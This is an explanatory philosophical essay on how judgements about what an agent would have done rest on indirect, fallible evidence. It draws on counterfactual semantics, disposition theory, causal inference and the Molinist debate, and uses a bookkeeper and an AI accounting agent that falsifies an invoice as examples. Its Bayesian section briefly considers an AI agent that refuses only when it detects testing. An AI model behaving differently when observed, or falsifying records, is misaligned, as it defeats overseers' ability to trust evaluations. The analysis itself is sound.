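# How we judge what an agent would have done, and why such judgements are indirect and fallible

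## What it means to say what an agent would have done

People often judge an agent partly by what it would have done in circumstances that never came about. A court may ask whether a driver would have braked if he had seen the sign, and an employer may ask whether a clerk would have stolen if the safe had been open. The answer is a counterfactual conditional, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can observe the circumstances it describes, so the attributor (the person or body making the judgement) has to work from evidence about what did happen.

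Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm has refused ten requests to put a false figure in the books, and the firm has a record of each refusal. Then her manager asks her to falsify an invoice, and she does it. Would she have refused if an auditor had been present, or if the sum had been larger? The same questions arise if an AI agent keeps the firm's accounts, its log shows ten refusals, and it writes the false invoice when the manager asks.

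Developers usually build such an agent on a language model, a large neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The model produces its output piece by piece, usually drawing at random from the likelier continuations, so it may refuse a request on one occasion and comply with the same request on another. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A model becomes an AI agent when software lets it act through tools (opening the ledger, issuing an invoice, sending an email) and feeds the result of each action back to it as text. Its trained parameters normally stay the same between runs, so unlike the bookkeeper, it carries nothing over from yesterday's refusal unless the software includes a record of it in the text the model receives.

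### Counterfactual conditionals and similarity

A conditional has an "if" part, the antecedent, and a "then" part, the consequent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses a well-known pair of sentences to show how counterfactual conditionals differ from ordinary indicative ones. The indicative "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed him. The counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows. The invoice example gives a similar pair. "If the bookkeeper didn't falsify it, someone else did" follows from the invoice being false. "If she hadn't falsified it, someone else would have" is a claim about how the firm works, and it needs different evidence.

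Knowing whether each part of a counterfactual is true does not settle whether the counterfactual is true. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1968) observed that someone may know whether the baseball player Willie Mays played in the American League, and whether he hit .400, and still not know whether he would have hit .400 had he played there. Stalnaker began by asking how people decide whether to believe a conditional. His answer, which extends a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, is that they add the antecedent to their beliefs as a hypothesis, change their other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and see whether the consequent is then true.

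He turned this procedure into a condition for truth. "If A, then B" is true when B is true in the possible situation where A holds and that otherwise differs least from the actual one. David Lewis developed a closely related account, on which the conditional is true when B holds in all the A-situations most similar to the actual one. This is a simplified version, which assumes that there are most similar situations rather than an endless series of ever closer ones. So whether the bookkeeper would have refused had an auditor been present depends on what she does in the situations that include an auditor and are otherwise most like that afternoon.

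The two accounts disagree about ties. Suppose that, with an auditor copied in, the AI agent's response would have depended on an even random draw. Stalnaker's rule selects a single situation, so either "it would have refused" or "it would not have refused" must be true, even if nobody can find out which. Lewis allows several situations to be equally close. If the agent refuses in some of them and not in others, both statements are false, and we can say only that it might have refused and might not have.

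On both accounts, a true counterfactual can become false when someone adds detail to its antecedent. Stalnaker's example is a match that would light if struck, but not if it had been soaked in water overnight and then struck. Similarly, the bookkeeper may be someone who would have refused if an auditor had been present, but not if that auditor had been in on the fraud. Establishing a counterfactual therefore does not establish a more detailed version of it.

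### Which facts to hold fixed

These definitions depend heavily on similarity, and situations can be similar in many respects. Nelson Goodman had already encountered this difficulty in 1947, also with a match. When we say "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", we assume that there was oxygen in the room and that the match was dry. We can't assume every actual fact, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. Goodman wanted to keep only the facts that would still have been true if the match had been struck, but that rule uses a counterfactual to explain counterfactuals.

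Whether a claim about what an agent would have done is right depends partly on context. In W. V. Quine's example, Julius Caesar is in command during the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, or catapults if it is about the weapons he knew. Lewis (1979) held that either claim is right in a suitable context, but that it is not right to assert both together.

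Lewis discussed a case there that is closer to the bookkeeper's. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, Jack is still angry, and Jim is proud. If Jim asked Jack for help today, would Jack help? If we assume the quarrel still happened, he would not. But somebody may object that Jim would never ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel and Jack would help. Lewis called this second kind of reasoning back-tracking. He thought that some special contexts allow it, but that people ordinarily hold the past fixed and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride.

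The auditor question has the same two readings. Few managers would ask for a false invoice in front of an auditor, so if the attributor reasons backwards from the auditor's presence, the manager never asks and the bookkeeper has nothing to refuse. If the attributor instead holds the afternoon fixed up to and including the request, the question is how she would answer with an auditor listening, which is usually what people judging her want to know. The question about the sum needs similar care. If the firm requires a second signature above a certain amount, a larger sum may mean that she would have had to deceive another person, unless the attributor stipulates otherwise.

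Overall resemblance is a poor guide to the choice. Lewis proposed it in 1973, and Kit Fine objected with the case of President Nixon, who has a button that launches nuclear missiles but never presses it. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like the actual one. Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranking. It matters most to avoid large, widespread breaches of natural law, then to keep as much of history as possible exactly as it was, and then to avoid even small, local breaches. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The short circuit requires an additional small breach and adds only approximate resemblance, so the world with the war counts as closer. For the bookkeeper, this means the imagined afternoon should match the real one until shortly before the change, but need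 not resemble it afterwards.

Even this ranking has trouble with a simple bet. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin comes up heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" sounds clearly true, yet it relies on keeping the result of a toss that came after you declined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such cases. The same puzzle arises in practice with the AI agent. Anyone who asks what it would have done with a larger sum must decide whether the random draw stays the same or is made again.

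Two attributors can therefore give opposite answers without either being wrong about the facts, if they hold different things fixed. It helps to specify a nearby scenario, which is a possible situation that differs from the actual one in only a few relevant respects. In the scenarios that matter most here, the manager still makes the request, the bookkeeper has the same character and history, and only the auditor or the sum is different.

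### What she would do, how often, and what she is able to do

"She would have refused" is easy to confuse with two neighbouring claims, one about her general tendency and one about her abilities.

A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A thing can have one without ever showing it, as a glass is fragile even if nobody strikes it. A counterfactual disposition, in an agent, is such a tendency across a range of circumstances, most of which never occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the simplest analysis: a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if it were struck. That analysis faces counterexamples, called finks, masks and mimics, in which something interferes between the disposition and the behaviour. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed instead that a thing has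 the disposition when it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which it is struck, with each case specified in every causally relevant detail. Their account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, since it can break in more of the cases.

On that view, a disposition to refuse is a matter of how often an agent would refuse across nearby scenarios, so it doesn't settle what she would do in any single one. Suppose the bookkeeper would refuse in ninety-five of every hundred nearby scenarios. She has a strong disposition to refuse, but the scenario with the larger sum may be one of the other five, perhaps because she is in debt and the manager would have offered her a share. Likewise, someone who nearly always complies might have refused on the one afternoon when an auditor was there.

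Critics of the proportional account have raised a difficulty with the figure of ninety-five. There are infinitely many possible scenarios, some surely count for more than others, and nobody has a settled way to weigh them. "She would usually refuse" means little until the speaker specifies a range of scenarios. The ten recorded refusals come from whatever requests people happened to make to her, which may be a poor sample of the relevant range.

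What an agent is able to do is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out a traditional analysis on which a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. A good golfer who misses an easy putt is a problem for this analysis, because he tried and failed but presumably had the ability to hole the ball. One reply separates general ability from specific ability. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve, while a player standing at the line with racquet and ball also has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving. On this reply, the golfer kept his general ability to sink such putts but lacked the specific ability on that occasion.

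Keith Lehrer gives a contrasting example of a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, which remind him of blood. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, but he is incapable of choosing to. If the bookkeeper's terror of her manager was like that, then it is true that she would have refused if she had tried, but it would still be wrong to say that she was able to refuse. In a less extreme case, she was able to refuse the larger sum but would not have done so. "She could have refused" and "she would have refused" need different evidence, although people switch between them in conversation.

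For the AI agent, the dispositional claim is safer to start with because any object can have dispositions. According to the encyclopedia's entry, only agents have abilities, their abilities are to perform actions, and what counts as an agent or an action is open to dispute.

### What the agent knew and what the attributor can know

Questions about what an agent would have done arise in discussions of responsibility because most accounts of responsibility require control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually recognise two conditions for praise or blame. The person must have had enough control over the action and been suitably aware of what she was doing. Many people understand control as the ability to do otherwise, and try to explain that ability with counterfactuals. *Are Abilities Dispositions?*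 places this move in the debate on free will.

Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do. Some argue that people could still have acted otherwise, because this means only that they would have done so had things been different. Incompatibilists reject that analysis. On another family of views, responsibility depends on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for acting otherwise and to act on them. This capacity also shows in how a person would act across a range of scenarios, most of which never happen.

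The awareness condition concerns what was in the agent's mind when she acted. Philosophers have proposed that she must be aware of what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and some alternative to it, though they dispute each requirement. The bookkeeper may meet all four, since she knew that the invoice was false, that falsifying it was wrong, that someone would lose money because of it, and that she could say no.

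An attributor cannot work out from this alone what she would have done with an auditor present. The attributor needs evidence for that, and may lack it even when everything about her state of mind at the time is clear. She may not know either. When she says afterwards that she would never have done it in front of an auditor, she too is an attributor, judging how she would have acted in a situation she was never in.

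### Indirect and fallible evidence

Stalnaker argues that we can have evidence about a situation that never existed because it is mostly made out of the actual one. He imagines wondering what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The scenario contains the same history up to yesterday and the same boss, with the same habits and dispositions, and differs mainly in the request. He could learn more about it by watching the boss respond to a similar request from somebody else, or by asking the secretary what mood the boss was in. Such facts would not be decisive, Stalnaker says, but they would be relevant because the boss they describe is also the boss in the scenario.

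Evidence of this kind is indirect because it bears on the unobserved scenario only through an assumption that links the scenario to something observed. The bookkeeper's ten refusals bear on the auditor question if whatever led her to refuse before would also have influenced her that afternoon. If she refused because she disliked fraud, that assumption is fairly plausible, although her compliance with the manager already casts some doubt on it. If she refused because the earlier requests came from junior colleagues who had no power over her, the same ten refusals are much weaker evidence.

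The evidence is also fallible, because the conclusion could be false even if the evidence were exactly the same. A conclusion based on fallible evidence can still be reasonable, and it can still be knowledge. A passenger can know from the timetable that her train leaves at eight, although trains are sometimes cancelled. Philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires beyond true belief. One proposal, Ernest Sosa's safety condition, is roughly that the belief could not easily have been false. An attributor with good evidence about the bookkeeper can meet that condition without ruling out every way of being wrong.

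A true belief can still rest on poor evidence. Gideon Rosen describes a man called Dorfman who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman correctly believes that the powder is arsenic, but he does not know it, because he should not have trusted the chemist. Rosen holds that this lack of knowledge makes Dorfman no less to blame. But someone judging what an agent would have done needs good evidence as well as a true belief, so a correct guess about what the bookkeeper would have done is a poor basis for blaming her.

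Alan Hájek has defended the more radical view that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. For example, quantum mechanics gives a tiny chance that all the air molecules in my office would tunnel out of it. So if I were in my office, the air might leave, which seems inconsistent with the claim that if I were in my office, I would breathe normally. The same doubt applies to the bookkeeper even without quantum mechanics, since there was surely some chance that she would have given in with an auditor beside her.

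Philosophers have objected to different parts of Hájek's argument. Karen Lewis holds that speakers in ordinary contexts are right to ignore such remote possibilities. Orri Stefánsson accepts that the air might have left but denies that this makes the counterfactual false. He thinks it threatens only our ability to know that the counterfactual is true. Both replies have their critics. Someone judging what the bookkeeper would have done can avoid much of the dispute by claiming only that the bookkeeper would very probably have refused. Hájek's argument relies on statements about what the chances would have been, so it gives no reason to reject a claim of that form.

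## Why observed behaviour cannot settle what an agent would do

The bookkeeper's ten refusals do not settle whether she would have refused on another occasion, even though they look like ten passed tests of her honesty. To conclude that she would have, we must infer from the refusals that she was disposed to refuse, and then from that disposition that she would have acted on it. The first inference can fail because an agent may show a behaviour without being disposed to it, and the second because an agent may not act on a disposition she has. Even when neither fails, quite different dispositions may produce the same record.

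### Finks, masks and mimics

According to what Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls the simple conditional analysis, having a disposition just means that the response would follow if the stimulus occurred. If this were right, the first inference would be easy. An irascible man would be one who would get angry if someone provoked him, so provoking him would settle whether he was irascible at that moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed the analysis, but Lewis thought that C. B. Martin had refuted it.

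Martin's counterexample involves a wire and a device he called an electro-fink. A wire is live if and only if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. This wire is dead, but the device senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live before they touch. The wire would therefore conduct if a conductor touched it, although it is not live now. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor arrives, so that the live wire would not conduct. In both cases, the test changes the property it was supposed to reveal. Lewis pointed out that an ordinary fast circuit-breaker does much the same thing as the reverse version. It lets a current start but stops it before it can electrocute anyone.

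A fink can also affect a person. Suppose the bookkeeper is willing to falsify invoices. Whenever anyone asks her for an unsupported entry, the firm's software shows her a notice about a colleague who went to prison for fraud, and she immediately becomes too frightened to do it. She refuses every request, even though she was willing until she was asked. The opposite can happen to an honest bookkeeper if the manager's request comes with a threat that destroys her resolve before she answers.

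A mask prevents a disposition from showing without removing it. The standard example is a fragile glass in protective packing. The packing keeps the glass from breaking when somebody drops the parcel, but it doesn't change the glass itself. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, suggests that drunkenness can interfere with a person's capacities in a comparable way. A bookkeeper who signs a false invoice while drunk may be as honest as she was before she drank.

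With a mimic, the behaviour appears without the disposition. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but Lewis thought calling it fragile was misleading at best. He also describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother. People who bother Willie come to harm, but the disposition that protects him is his brother's.

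An accounting system could have the same role for the bookkeeper as the brother did in the earlier example. If it rejects every entry that lacks a matching purchase order, her books will contain no false invoices, even if she is willing to write them. Similarly, the ten refusals in the AI agent's log might come from a separate filter that the developer placed between the model and the ledger.

Whether such an indirect route matters depends on the disposition. Lewis's example is HIV, which people call a lethal virus even though it kills mainly by disabling the body's defences against other infections. Fragility, by contrast, seems to require a more direct process. Words for character raise the same issue. A bookkeeper who refuses only because she expects an auditor to catch her has a disposition to refuse, at least in a firm with auditors, but many people would hesitate to call it honesty.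 The distinction matters to someone judging her character, though not to someone who only wants to predict her conduct in that firm.

### Lewis's repair, and why masks still trouble it

Lewis tried to save the conditional analysis by looking at what underlies a disposition. A fragile glass has some property, presumably to do with its molecular structure, that, together with a blow, causes it to break. Lewis called this property the causal basis of the fragility. A fink removes the basis or supplies a missing one, so Lewis asked what would happen if the object kept the basis it already had. On his analysis, x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause x to give r.

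This deals with the live wire and its circuit-breaker. The wire has free electrons, and it would conduct if it kept whatever makes it live while the conductor touched it. B has to be intrinsic, meaning that the thing has it regardless of its surroundings, because otherwise Willie would count as dangerous because of his brother. B also has to be part of the cause, which rules out properties such as the colour of the glass. Lewis added that the blow and B must make up the whole cause, as far as the glass's own properties go. Without that condition, a glass would already count as fragile if it had half of what it needed to break and would gain the other half when struck.

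We cannot tell whether a glass would break by imagining the blow while holding everything about the glass fixed. A glass that stayed exactly as it was could not bend or vibrate, so, as Lewis notes, it would not break. Similarly, if we ask how the bookkeeper would respond to a threat while holding her whole state of mind fixed, we are imagining that she never takes the threat in.

Masks are harder to deal with. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure when somebody drops it, but it still doesn't break. On Lewis's analysis, it is therefore not disposed to break, although it seems as fragile as any other glass. In the parallel case of a poison and its antidote, Lewis preferred to describe the stimulus more exactly, by saying that a poison is disposed to kill someone who takes it without the antidote. Likewise, we could say the packed glass is disposed to break when someone strikes it without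 its packing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension between this answer and Lewis's own case against the simple analysis. Lewis imagined a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that makes it unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it. He insisted that the glass is still fragile because it is an exact duplicate of unprotected glasses from the same production line, and exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. But the packed glass also has unpacked duplicates that are plainly disposed to break when struck, so by the same principle the packed glass has that disposition too.

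Another objection to listing the exceptions, which Turyn takes up from Stephen Mumford, is that infinitely many things could mask a disposition, so no list would be complete. A general clause such as "in ideal conditions" is too broad. As Manley and Wasserman argue, even a sheet of paper would break if dropped in conditions ideal for breaking. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen instead defend the simple analysis and accept that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, keeps Lewis's approach but adds an independence requirement. Roughly, we must suppose that the blow affects the outcome only by interacting with the causal basis.

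These philosophers mostly agree about what would happen to the glass with and without its packing, but they disagree about which of those facts the word "disposed" describes. Anyone who attributes a disposition can avoid much of this dispute by specifying the conditions. "She would have refused if she had been sober" and "she would have refused, drunk as she was" are separate claims, and good evidence for the first may be poor evidence for the second.

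Conduct alone does not reveal which conditions influenced it. Turyn argues that the actual course of events can't show whether something masks a disposition, since bubble wrap masks a glass's disposition to break even if nobody ever drops the glass. Dropping it may not settle the matter either. If the wrap reduces the chance of breaking from 100% to 10%, the glass will sometimes break despite the mask. Some dispositions are also probabilistic without any mask, so a fair coin can land heads even though nothing has masked its disposition to land tails.

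If the bookkeeper falsifies an invoice, she may never have been disposed to refuse, the threat may have destroyed that disposition, or she may have been too drunk to act on it. She may also be someone who refuses ninety-five times in a hundred and happened to give in this time. A refusal has as many possible explanations, including the software and the frightening notice. So neither passing nor failing a test proves whether she has the disposition. To rule out an interferer, the attributor needs evidence about the interferer itself, such as how the software works or how much the bookkeeper had drunk.

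### One agent, one occasion, one outcome

A manufacturer who wonders whether a packed glass is fragile can drop an unpacked one from the same production line, but there is no duplicate of the bookkeeper to test. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland described this difficulty in general terms and called it the fundamental problem of causal inference. The bookkeeper has two potential outcomes that afternoon: what she does with an auditor present and what she does without one. The auditor's effect on her is the difference between them. She goes through the afternoon only once, so we observe at most one outcome, and better measurement would not supply the other because it never happened.

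Suppose a bookkeeper falsifies an invoice on request when no auditor is present, and we want to know what she would have done with an auditor there. We could repeat the request the next day with an auditor present, but we could infer the answer from her response only if the delay made no difference and falsifying the first invoice had not changed her. If we tested another bookkeeper instead, we would have to assume that the two are alike in whatever matters. Holland recognised that scientists often rely on such assumptions with good reason, but we can't verify them from the observations alone.

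Researchers can also estimate an average effect across many people. Suppose they ask 200 bookkeepers to falsify an invoice, and randomly choose 100 of them to have an auditor in the room. Ninety refuse with the auditor present and sixty refuse without one. If these invented figures match the true rates, the auditor's presence raises the refusal rate by thirty percentage points.

Forty in every hundred bookkeepers falsify the invoice when no auditor is present, and ten in every hundred would falsify it with an auditor there. Suppose a bookkeeper falsified it with no auditor present. If the ten all belong to the original forty, an auditor would have stopped the other thirty. If none of them do, because the auditor's presence provokes ten people who would otherwise have refused, an auditor would have stopped all forty. The chance that this bookkeeper would have refused with an auditor there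 is therefore between 75% and 100%, assuming nothing else distinguishes her from the rest. A bigger experiment of the same kind would not narrow that range, because it would still observe each person under only one condition.

### What ten refusals are worth

Repeated conduct can still make one hypothesis more probable than another, and a small calculation shows by how much. On the morning before the manager's request, the attributor knows only about the ten refusals. Hypothesis A is that the bookkeeper always refuses, and hypothesis B is that she refuses only when she believes somebody is watching. The attributor initially considers A and B equally likely and treats the ten occasions as independent.

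By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the probability of the evidence if A is true to its probability if B is true. If A is true, ten refusals are certain. If B is true, she has to believe on all ten occasions that somebody is watching. Suppose she believes this 90% of the time. Then the probability of ten refusals is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If the odds were even to begin with, they are now about 2.9 to 1 in favour of A, which makes A about 74% probable. This result depends heavily on the 90% figure.

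| How often she believes she is watched, if B is true | Probability of ten refusals if B is true | Odds in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.001 | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.0000001 | nearly 10 million to 1 |

Her ten refusals are nearly decisive if she seldom feels watched in the office, but even a thousand would not favour either hypothesis if she always does. A single refusal when she was certain that nobody was watching would rule out B. Anyone judging her by her record therefore has to find out whether she believed she was being watched each time, which the number of refusals doesn't show. The same calculation applies to an AI agent whose refusals all come from tests, if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

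The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose her belief depends on a single camera, which she thinks either works on all ten occasions or is broken on all ten, and there is a 90% chance she thinks it works. Then the probability of ten refusals if B is true is 0.9 rather than 0.35. The odds in favour of A are only 1.1 to 1, so the ten refusals provide little more evidence than one would.

The starting odds also matter. Someone who began by thinking B nine times as likely as A would still think B more probable after ten refusals at the 90% figure, with A at about 24%. Choosing those odds is partly an empirical matter, since it depends on how consistently people behave across situations.

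That afternoon, the bookkeeper falsifies the manager's invoice. This refutes A, however strongly the ten refusals had supported it. B is still possible if she thought nobody was watching. Another hypothesis, C, is also possible: she refuses junior colleagues and gives in to her manager, whether or not anyone is watching. Suppose the attributor learns that all ten earlier requests came from junior colleagues, that the bookkeeper believed she was being watched each time, and that she believed she was alone with the manager that afternoon. B and C then both fit all eleven occasions.

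This is a case of underdetermination, in which the same observations fit two or more incompatible hypotheses. B and C also give opposite answers to the attributor's original question, since she would have refused with an auditor present if B is true, but would have falsified the invoice in front of him if C is true. More occasions of the same two kinds would not help to decide between them. The attributor would need a different kind of occasion, such as one on which a junior colleague asked her when she thought nobody was watching. Bayes' theorem can't show that C is missing from the list, because it only compares hypotheses that somebody has thought of.

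### How much a clean record says about rare acts

Suppose we want to know how often an agent would do something it has never yet done, which we can call a failure. If it fails at a constant rate p on independent occasions, the probability of n occasions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 occasions, that probability is just under 5%. So after 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. The rule is inaccurate when there are very few trials. For ten trials without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is about 26%.

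The confidence level describes how the method performs. If the true rate were above the limit, a run this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because calculating that probability would require starting odds, as in the Bayesian example.

For an AI agent that handles many invoices, a 1% limit on the failure rate may be too high. An agent that falsifies one invoice in a thousand has about a 74% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. It would then falsify about ten of its first ten thousand invoices. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

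The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Three hundred refusals of small requests from junior colleagues put no limit on how often the agent would give in to a manager who wanted a large sum. If the agent could tell that the trials were tests, it might have behaved differently than it would in ordinary work.

### Undetermined choices and the grounding objection

So far the difficulty has been finding out what the bookkeeper would have done. Some philosophers doubt that there is a fact to find out when a choice is free in the incompatibilist's sense, meaning that neither logic nor prior causes determine it.

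The dispute goes back to the 1580s, when Jesuit and Dominican theologians disagreed about divine grace and free will. The Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows what every possible free creature would freely do in every possible situation, and can plan history accordingly. The Jesuits called this middle knowledge, and the view is now known as Molinism. One of their favourite proofs was a story in the first book of Samuel. David is in the city of Keilah and hears that Saul plans to besiege it. He asks God whether Saul will come and whether the people of Keilah will hand him over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither happens. The Jesuits concluded that God knew what Saul and the people of Keilah would freely have done if David had stayed.

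Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, asks what could make it true that Saul would have besieged the city if David had stayed there. A prediction can be true because the event later happens, but this siege never happened. Nothing made it inevitable either, if Saul's choice was free. Saul's intentions and character support only the claim that he would probably have besieged the city, because a free agent can change his mind or act out of character. Adams adds that this weaker claim was enough for a prudent David to act on. His argument that nothing makes the stronger claim true has become known as the grounding objection.

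Molina answered that God's mind is perfect enough to know with certainty what is in itself uncertain. His fellow Jesuit Francisco Suárez rejected this, arguing that nobody, not even God, can understand more about a thing than there is to understand. Suárez supposed instead that each possible agent has either the property of being one who would freely do the act in that situation or the property of being one who would not, and that nothing further explains which. Adams replied that he did not understand what such a property would be, though he admitted that it is hard to refute someone who claims to understand it.

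Alvin Plantinga appealed to similarity between possible situations, as Stalnaker and Lewis had done. Adams did not think this supplied the missing ground. A world in which David stays and Saul never attacks may be more similar overall to actual history than one with a siege, but this is irrelevant to what Saul would have done. Similarity in Saul's character is relevant, but this appeals to character again, which supports only a claim about what he would probably have done.

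Plantinga also replied that some claims about what free agents would do could be true, and that this is clearer than the principle that every truth needs a ground of this kind. Craig (2001) develops this reply in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the "Grounding Objection"*, pointing to truths such as "Dinosaurs are extinct today", which no existing dinosaur can make true. Many philosophers who think truths generally need something in the world to make them true allow exceptions, and Craig says he has found no argument that rules out claims about free choices as exceptions. He adds that we often seem to know such claims and that we plan our lives around them.

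The appeal to planning is weak because planning needs only probabilities. David could leave Keilah, and a firm can hire an auditor, without knowing for certain what anyone would do. Craig's point about grounds is stronger, since the principle that every truth needs a ground is disputed. But even if he were right, this would not much help someone judging what the bookkeeper would have done. A fact about her free choice beyond her character, motives and circumstances would leave no trace in the evidence, so a human could still establish only that she would probably have refused. If there is no such fact, that probability is the most that could be true. And if prior causes determined her choice, it was not free in this sense, and the grounding objection does not arise.

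### Are most counterfactuals false?

In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek argues for a much broader conclusion that does not depend on free will. He begins with a coin that nobody will ever toss. If the outcome of a toss is a matter of chance, he says, it is false that the coin would land heads if tossed, because nothing settles which way it would land.

A heavy bias towards heads does not change this. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.999999, and that a chance this high makes it true that the coin would land heads. If the coin were tossed 100 million times, the first toss would land heads, so would the second, and so on through the series, which implies that every toss would land heads. But the chance of that is only about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same standard the coin would not land heads every time, which contradicts the first conclusion. Hájek concludes that a high chance never makes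 a "would" claim true, because a long enough series produces the same contradiction for any threshold short of certainty.

The bookkeeper's case has the same structure. If she has a 99.9% chance of refusing each of a thousand independent requests, the chance that she refuses them all is only about 37%. She would probably agree to at least one, even though we might say of each request that she would refuse it.

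In Hájek's view, most counterfactuals would be false even if determinism were true, because they leave too much open. "If I were to jump, I would come down" does not specify the exact state of every molecule, and he argues that a few of the possible starting states would lead to something bizarre. With people, ordinary details can change the outcome. "If an auditor had been present" leaves open which auditor and whether he was paying attention, and the bookkeeper might have refused with some auditors and not with others.

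One reply is that bizarre outcomes occur only in remote possibilities, not in the situations most similar to the actual one. Hájek answers with a coin connected to a doomsday machine. If the coin lands heads, life goes on as usual, and if it lands tails, the machine destroys the world. A world in which it lands heads seems much more like ours, but that is no reason to think it would land heads. Lewis could say, as he did about Nixon's button, that approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. Hájek responds that it would have to count for nothing, since giving it even slight weight would favour heads. Hájek (2025) argues for replacing the "most similar worlds" approach with one based on conditional chances.

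Hájek thinks that "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false but usually acceptable to assert, because it is close to a true claim, that I would come down with very high chance. He compares this to a rounding error, and he does not want people to stop using counterfactuals. He also concedes that some ordinary counterfactuals with "probably" are true, such as the claim that if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, very probably nobody else would have.

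This concession is less secure for free acts, which Hájek suspects may have no objective chances. A free agent could make the frequency of an act whatever she liked, so the act seems to have no particular chance. If he is right, "very probably" can't refer to an objective chance when the claim is about a free choice. It can still describe how strongly the evidence supports one answer over another, as probability did in the Bayesian example.

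In *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, Stefánsson (2017) tries to save plain "would" claims by proposing that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which nothing else explains. Suárez proposed similar facts, but only about free choices. Nobody can observe such facts, so Stefánsson also has to say when we may assert them or claim to know them. The proposal therefore leaves open what evidence would support a judgement about what an agent would have done.

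Contextualists think that people may properly ignore remote possibilities in ordinary conversation. Hájek objects that chances don't go away when people stop thinking about them. He accepts that context affects whether a claim is acceptable to assert, but denies that it affects whether the claim is true. The contextualist reply is most plausible for events such as air molecules tunnelling out of an office. It helps less with the bookkeeper, because the possibility that she would have given in is what the attributor is investigating.

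Timothy Williamson asks how people come to know counterfactuals. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he imagines seeing a rock slide down a mountain into a bush and wondering where it would have gone if the bush had not been there. He pictures the slope without the bush, relies on his ordinary expectations about rocks, and concludes that the rock would have ended up in a lake. Williamson holds that this kind of imagining uses the same abilities as ordinary judgements about the world, so a general distrust of it would be hard to keep from spreading to those judgements. He doesn't think it is infallible, and in *Counterpossibles* he attributes some mistaken judgements about counterfactuals with impossible antecedents to a fallible heuristic that people use without reflection.

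This is good reason to think that we can know something about what would have happened, but some of these judgements are more trustworthy than others, because imagination is only as reliable as the expectations that guide it. Most people have seen plenty of things roll downhill, but few have watched a frightened bookkeeper answer her manager in front of an auditor. Those who try to picture it may be drawing on how they hope they would behave.

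These arguments support modesty about what an agent would have done, but not general scepticism, because good enough evidence can still justify the claim that an agent "very probably would" have acted in a certain way. The difference between "would" and "very probably would" can seem pedantic in a single case, but it matters across many judgements. Suppose a firm investigates twenty clerks and correctly puts the probability that each would have refused in front of an auditor at 95%. If the cases are independent, the chance that all twenty would have refused is only about 36%. On average, one would have given in, and the firm's evidence may not show which.

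## How responsibility depends on what an agent would have done

The bookkeeper falsified the invoice, and the evidence does not show whether she would have refused with an auditor present. How much this matters to blaming her depends on what responsibility requires. If it requires that she could have refused, anyone judging her has to find out about her abilities. If it requires only that the false invoice came from greed or indifference, it may be enough to know what she did and why. Many philosophers hold an intermediate view, on which she need not have been able to refuse, but the process that led her to act must have been the kind that responds to reasons.

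### Frankfurt's case against alternative possibilities

According to the principle of alternative possibilities, a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. Incompatibilists often combine this principle with the claim that nobody in a deterministic world could have done otherwise, and conclude that nobody in such a world is responsible for anything. Compatibilists had usually disputed the claim about deterministic worlds, but in 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle itself.

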